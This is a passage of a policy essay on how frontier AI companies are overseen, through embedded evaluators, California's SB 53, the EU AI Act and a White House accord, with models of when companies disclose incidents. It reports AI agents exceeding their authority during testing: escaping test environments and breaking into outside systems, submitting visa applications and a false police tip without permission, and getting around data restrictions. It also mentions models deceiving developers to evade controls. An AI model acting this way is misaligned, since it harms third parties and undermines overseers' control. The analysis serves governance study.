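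Executives may also be guarded with evaluators, as in the model of friendly boards. Evaluators who can read the code and records depend less on what executives tell them, but records won't fully explain why executives made a decision. None of the current arrangements has lasted long enough to show whether staff become more or less candid. To find out, a company should count the concerns staff raise and also ask in an anonymous survey which concerns they kept to themselves, since the count would miss those.

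### If a finding became expensive

So far, evaluators' findings have done the companies little harm. Anthropic has probably faced the most uncomfortable consequence. NPR reports that METR's findings about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. A finding that delayed a major model by several months would be a much harder test for a company.

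Suppose such a delay would cost a company $5 billion, while ending the evaluations would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. A company that cared only about money would end them. A company that cared about safety might also end them if its executives believed that the evaluators were wrong and that a less careful rival would benefit from the delay. Anthropic used a similar argument about rivals when it withdrew its promise to stop training, so there is some precedent for a sincere company abandoning a commitment that had become expensive.

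A company is more likely to reduce an evaluator's access gradually than to break with the evaluator openly. It could answer requests more slowly, redact more or agree to a narrower subject next time, and each step would look minor. Fixed terms make this easier, because OpenAI can let the arrangements lapse without breaking any agreement once Apollo's four months and the six weeks described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are over. Anthropic's promise of permanent access is stronger in this respect, since Anthropic would have to withdraw the promise to end the access.

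Charnock and colleagues point to another problem with relying on companies to admit evaluators voluntarily. A company that admits them risks bad publicity and legal trouble that other companies avoid by keeping evaluators out. Over time, this could discourage the more careful companies from granting deep access. A law that required every frontier company to admit evaluators would remove that disadvantage.

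### Growing close to the host

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will get to know them, and many will like them. Both groups have similar training and worry about the same dangers. The evaluators may also want a job at the company one day.

The banking precedent that Amodei cites is a warning. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. Its supervisory teams included people stationed at the largest banks. Beim reported in 2009 that many of the people he interviewed thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. These were opinions gathered after the crisis, and they cannot establish how much the supervisors' closeness to the banks contributed to it.

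Better evidence comes from factories that supply global brands. In a 2016 paper, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. Conditions may have improved between visits, though the researchers tried to account for this. Auditors with more training reported more violations, so training may partly offset these effects.

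Cooling-off periods are a common remedy, and there are two kinds. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss rules that stop an evaluator from joining a competitor of the host, which protect the host's secrets. A rule protects the evaluator's independence only if it covers jobs at the host itself. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, and an overseer should want to know which kind they are.

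Another remedy is to rotate the evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to a different plant within seven years. AI companies change so fast that seven years would be far too long, but replacing evaluators every few months would waste most of what they had learned. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, everyone would stay for three years and a third of the team would always be in their first year. METR could also have the newcomers assess some of the same evidence as their colleagues before hearing their conclusions. If the newcomers regularly found more to worry about, their colleagues might have been there too long.

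## Laws and voluntary rules for frontier AI in the United States and Europe

An AI company can end an outside evaluation it volunteered for, but it cannot opt out of a law. By December 2026 California and the European Union both had laws on frontier AI in force, while the US federal government relied mostly on a voluntary agreement. California's legislators assumed that companies know which safety rules they need but may not follow them without outside scrutiny. European legislators also let companies write much of their own safety policy, but expected that a regulator would sometimes have to test a model itself or take it off the market. The federal agreement, which President Trump made with the companies, is based on the assumption that they will police themselves.

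The table lists the main terms. The Californian thresholds and deadlines come from Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*, and the European fines come from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model, so the number of operations roughly measures the model's scale.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
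| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models that may pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The six companies that signed |
| Who checks | State officials, using what companies and their staff report | The European Commission's AI Office, which can test models | Internal reviewers, outside auditors and company boards |
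| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | "Immediately", according to a later White House statement |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |

### California makes companies keep their own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The 2024 proposals had included mandatory outside audits and "kill switches" for shutting models down. SB 53 focuses on transparency instead (Silberman and Craig, 2025). Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

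Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards and can change them, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks it sees in models that only its own staff use.

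In Jensen and Meckling's terms, SB 53 turns a company's safety promise into a bond, but only a small one. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a violation such as failing to publish a framework or to report a critical incident. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

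The law also penalises companies for breaking their promises but hardly at all for making weak ones. A developer that promises to stop training if a particular test goes badly takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". Careful companies may therefore make their commitments vaguer on their lawyers' advice. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, since outsiders can compare them and see which companies have promised very little.

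In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it had written the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. A regulator who only enforces a company's own framework will keep facing this problem.

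### Europe can test a model and withdraw it

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Developers who follow it write a safety framework, much as in California, but also send the AI Office a report on each model and normally have outside evaluators assess the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

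The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, then order changes, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose fines for breaches of the Act, including misleading answers to its questions. These powers come close to the escalating sanctions of responsive regulation, and the harshest is much more intimidating than any California has.

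The Commission has so far used only its mildest enforcement power, the request for information. In October 2026 its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed incidents that summer in which AI agents at both companies left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies volunteered and judged them insufficient.

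According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as of 6 December and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, it had only sent the companies questions and was still assessing their answers. It also wanted to know whether the AI agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

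*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they believed they were testing in a closed environment. The Commission could answer that AI agents attacking someone else's computers were in the real world, whatever their developers intended. Stanciuc's account also mentions the possibility of treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

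If the companies won this argument, Europe's strong powers would begin only when a company releases a model. California's law is much weaker, but it would then reach further inside companies, because the frameworks and risk summaries it requires must cover internal use. Much of the danger now arises before release, so whether the European law covers that period could matter more than the size of its fines.

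### Washington's "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies met President Trump and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

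The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing. According to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they range from internal controls and risk reviews to outside auditors, whose reports each company's board would review independently (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). These layers are sensible, and most are consistent with agency theory. But the accord gives no one outside the companies the power to act if a layer fails. It mentions possible future laws, and Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

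The government trusted the industry less than the signing ceremony suggested. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, had opened an investigation of the industry weeks before the signing. Its chairman attended the ceremony and revealed the investigation the next morning. Trump had also threatened to use "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against AI companies if they tried to slow development. An executive who wanted to delay a dangerous model could therefore have faced more government pressure than one who wanted to release it.

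In ten days, the administration went from praising self-policing to demanding incident reports. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported a new set of incidents, Trump's Super Intelligence Force stated that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what penalties would apply. The statement also did not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately", and no law turned the demand into a clear duty.

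### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In late September Anthropic discovered further incidents. It told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

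Anthropic published a report the next day. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour covered in that report, including submitting forms without permission and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic said it had restricted some internet access during testing, and considered the new incidents less severe than some earlier ones. It did not name the agencies because some affected agencies had asked it not to.

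These disclosures count in the companies' favour, and California's law probably did not require the October one. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A batch of false visa applications seems to meet neither test. But self-interest could also explain Anthropic's disclosure. The State Department had the applications on file and might have traced them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors could have sued if it had hidden something important.

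On the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of the warnings from the newspaper. This is probably typical. Companies will often disclose an incident that has already affected outsiders, along with their fixes, but they have much less reason to disclose that someone had foreseen it.

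### When silence pays

A small calculation shows where a legal duty makes the most difference. Let c be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, q the chance that the incident comes out anyway, C what the company loses if it does, and F the fine for having hidden it. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

q > c / (C + F)

Suppose that disclosure costs $50 million in lost business and that exposure by someone else costs $200 million.

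| Fine for hiding the incident | Chance of exposure above which disclosure pays |
| --- | --- |
| No fine | 25% |
| $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | 24.9% |
| $1.5 billion, or 3% of a turnover of $50 billion | 2.9% |

If a model sends false information to a government website, the chance of exposure may well be above 25%, and even a selfish company would report the incident. The chance could be 5% when a model deceives its testers and nobody outside the company is affected. A selfish company would then keep quiet unless it faced a penalty like the European fine. Reporting duties are therefore most useful for incidents with no outside victim, which are the ones SB 53 defines most narrowly.

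In the model, a government can also discourage honesty. After Anthropic reported an incident, the Super Intelligence Force publicly called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Rivals with similar incidents in their records will have noticed. If such a reaction adds $30 million to the cost of disclosure, a company facing no fine will disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. An AI law could instead treat companies that report early much more leniently than those exposed by others, as American aviation does with pilots.

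Reporting duties don't help with incidents that the company hasn't noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report and looks safer. Anthropic took more than four months to find the visa application from May. To get complete reports, a regulator also has to require companies to look for incidents and have someone check how well they do it.

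### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees can make hiding an incident riskier. Suppose ten people know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an official. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the total rises to 26%, which would be just enough in the example above to make disclosure the better choice for the company, even without a fine. This only requires executives to realise that the secret may not last, not to fear their staff or think badly of them.

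SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. This protection covers reports to state or federal authorities and to people inside the company with power to investigate. The act also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, a useful precaution after OpenAI's exit agreements. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on the reports at least every three months. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general to act.

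But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected violation of law but offers little protection to those who report a dangerous practice that is legal. Embedded evaluators are not employees of the company they assess, so their protection depends on their contracts. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

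I think there is little risk that encouraging staff to go to the authorities will make a company's managers feel distrusted, though stewardship theorists might worry about this. A manager who wants to hear about problems loses little from an internal channel, and staff who care about the mission gain a way to act on it without resigning.

### Amodei's principles for a federal law

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation:

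- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- "Speed limits" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.
- Government and industry would pace the frontier, so that the most capable models improve more slowly.

The first three measures would mainly give outsiders better information. They extend SB 53 and the companies' own programmes, and would be a relatively small burden for Anthropic, which has already let evaluators in and publishes risk reports. The last two would restrict what a company may build. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards all five and hopes to formalise them.

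His request for regulation is consistent with stewardship. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training dangerous models, it argued that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. A law that bound every developer would remove that objection, so a company that had made the argument sincerely should want one. The request is also consistent with self-interest, because a speed limit that held every company to the same rate of improvement would keep the leaders in the lead. If the limit slowed only the most capable models, competitors could catch up, and Anthropic would be giving up something valuable. An outsider could learn more about Anthropic's motives from how it lobbies on which models to slow than from the essay.

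### Congress and the fate of state law

Congress has passed no such law, and the main proposals would also override state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. That would probably suspend much of SB 53. In return, the leading companies would be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained to Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

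In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Like the earlier draft, it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal state laws, and SB 53 remains in force.

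Whether overriding the state laws would be an improvement depends on what replaces them. Replacing SB 53 with audits and a power to block models would give the public more protection, but replacing it with the accord would remove the only American rules discussed here that a court can enforce. Three years is also a long freeze in this field, and if the federal agency proved weak, states could do nothing about it until the freeze ended.

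### Objections to heavier rules

Opponents of stricter laws point to their cost. If compliance takes 20 people at $500,000 each, it costs $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties and 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Delaying a release costs much more. A three-month delay to a model that would earn $1 billion a month costs its developer up to $3 billion in sales, and users go without any benefits the model would have provided in that time. The cost of delay is a strong argument against requiring official approval for every release, but a much weaker one against requiring disclosure or giving a regulator a rarely used power to block releases.

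Box-ticking is also a danger, as it was in nursing homes. SB 53 is especially vulnerable because a company can comply fully with a framework that requires little. More detailed rules would not necessarily help, since they could simply give companies a longer checklist. Europe's power to test models directly is a better solution, provided the AI Office chooses the tests and does not announce them too far in advance.

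Governments are short of the expertise this takes. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its staff can pass on an urgent warning, but they may struggle to tell whether a company's account of a misbehaving model makes sense. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but they are scarce. Boeing's regulator had far more experience than any AI agency and still lost track of a critical piece of software. Weak expertise is a reason to hire specialists before giving an agency complicated decisions, and an equally good reason not to leave the agency dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

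The remaining objection is that the largest companies will write the rules. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. But nearly all brokers who deal with the public must belong to that body, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies' authority has no such agency above it. Its founders could agree on standards that suit their own models, or that a smaller competitor could not afford to meet.

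The companies know more about these models than anyone else, so a public agency should not write standards without them. It could let the industry body propose standards and carry out routine checks, as the stockbrokers' industry body does, while keeping the power to reject a standard, repeat a test and punish a company that the body had excused. Congress would have to create that agency or give an existing one the job. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says that Trump has no interest in new regulations.
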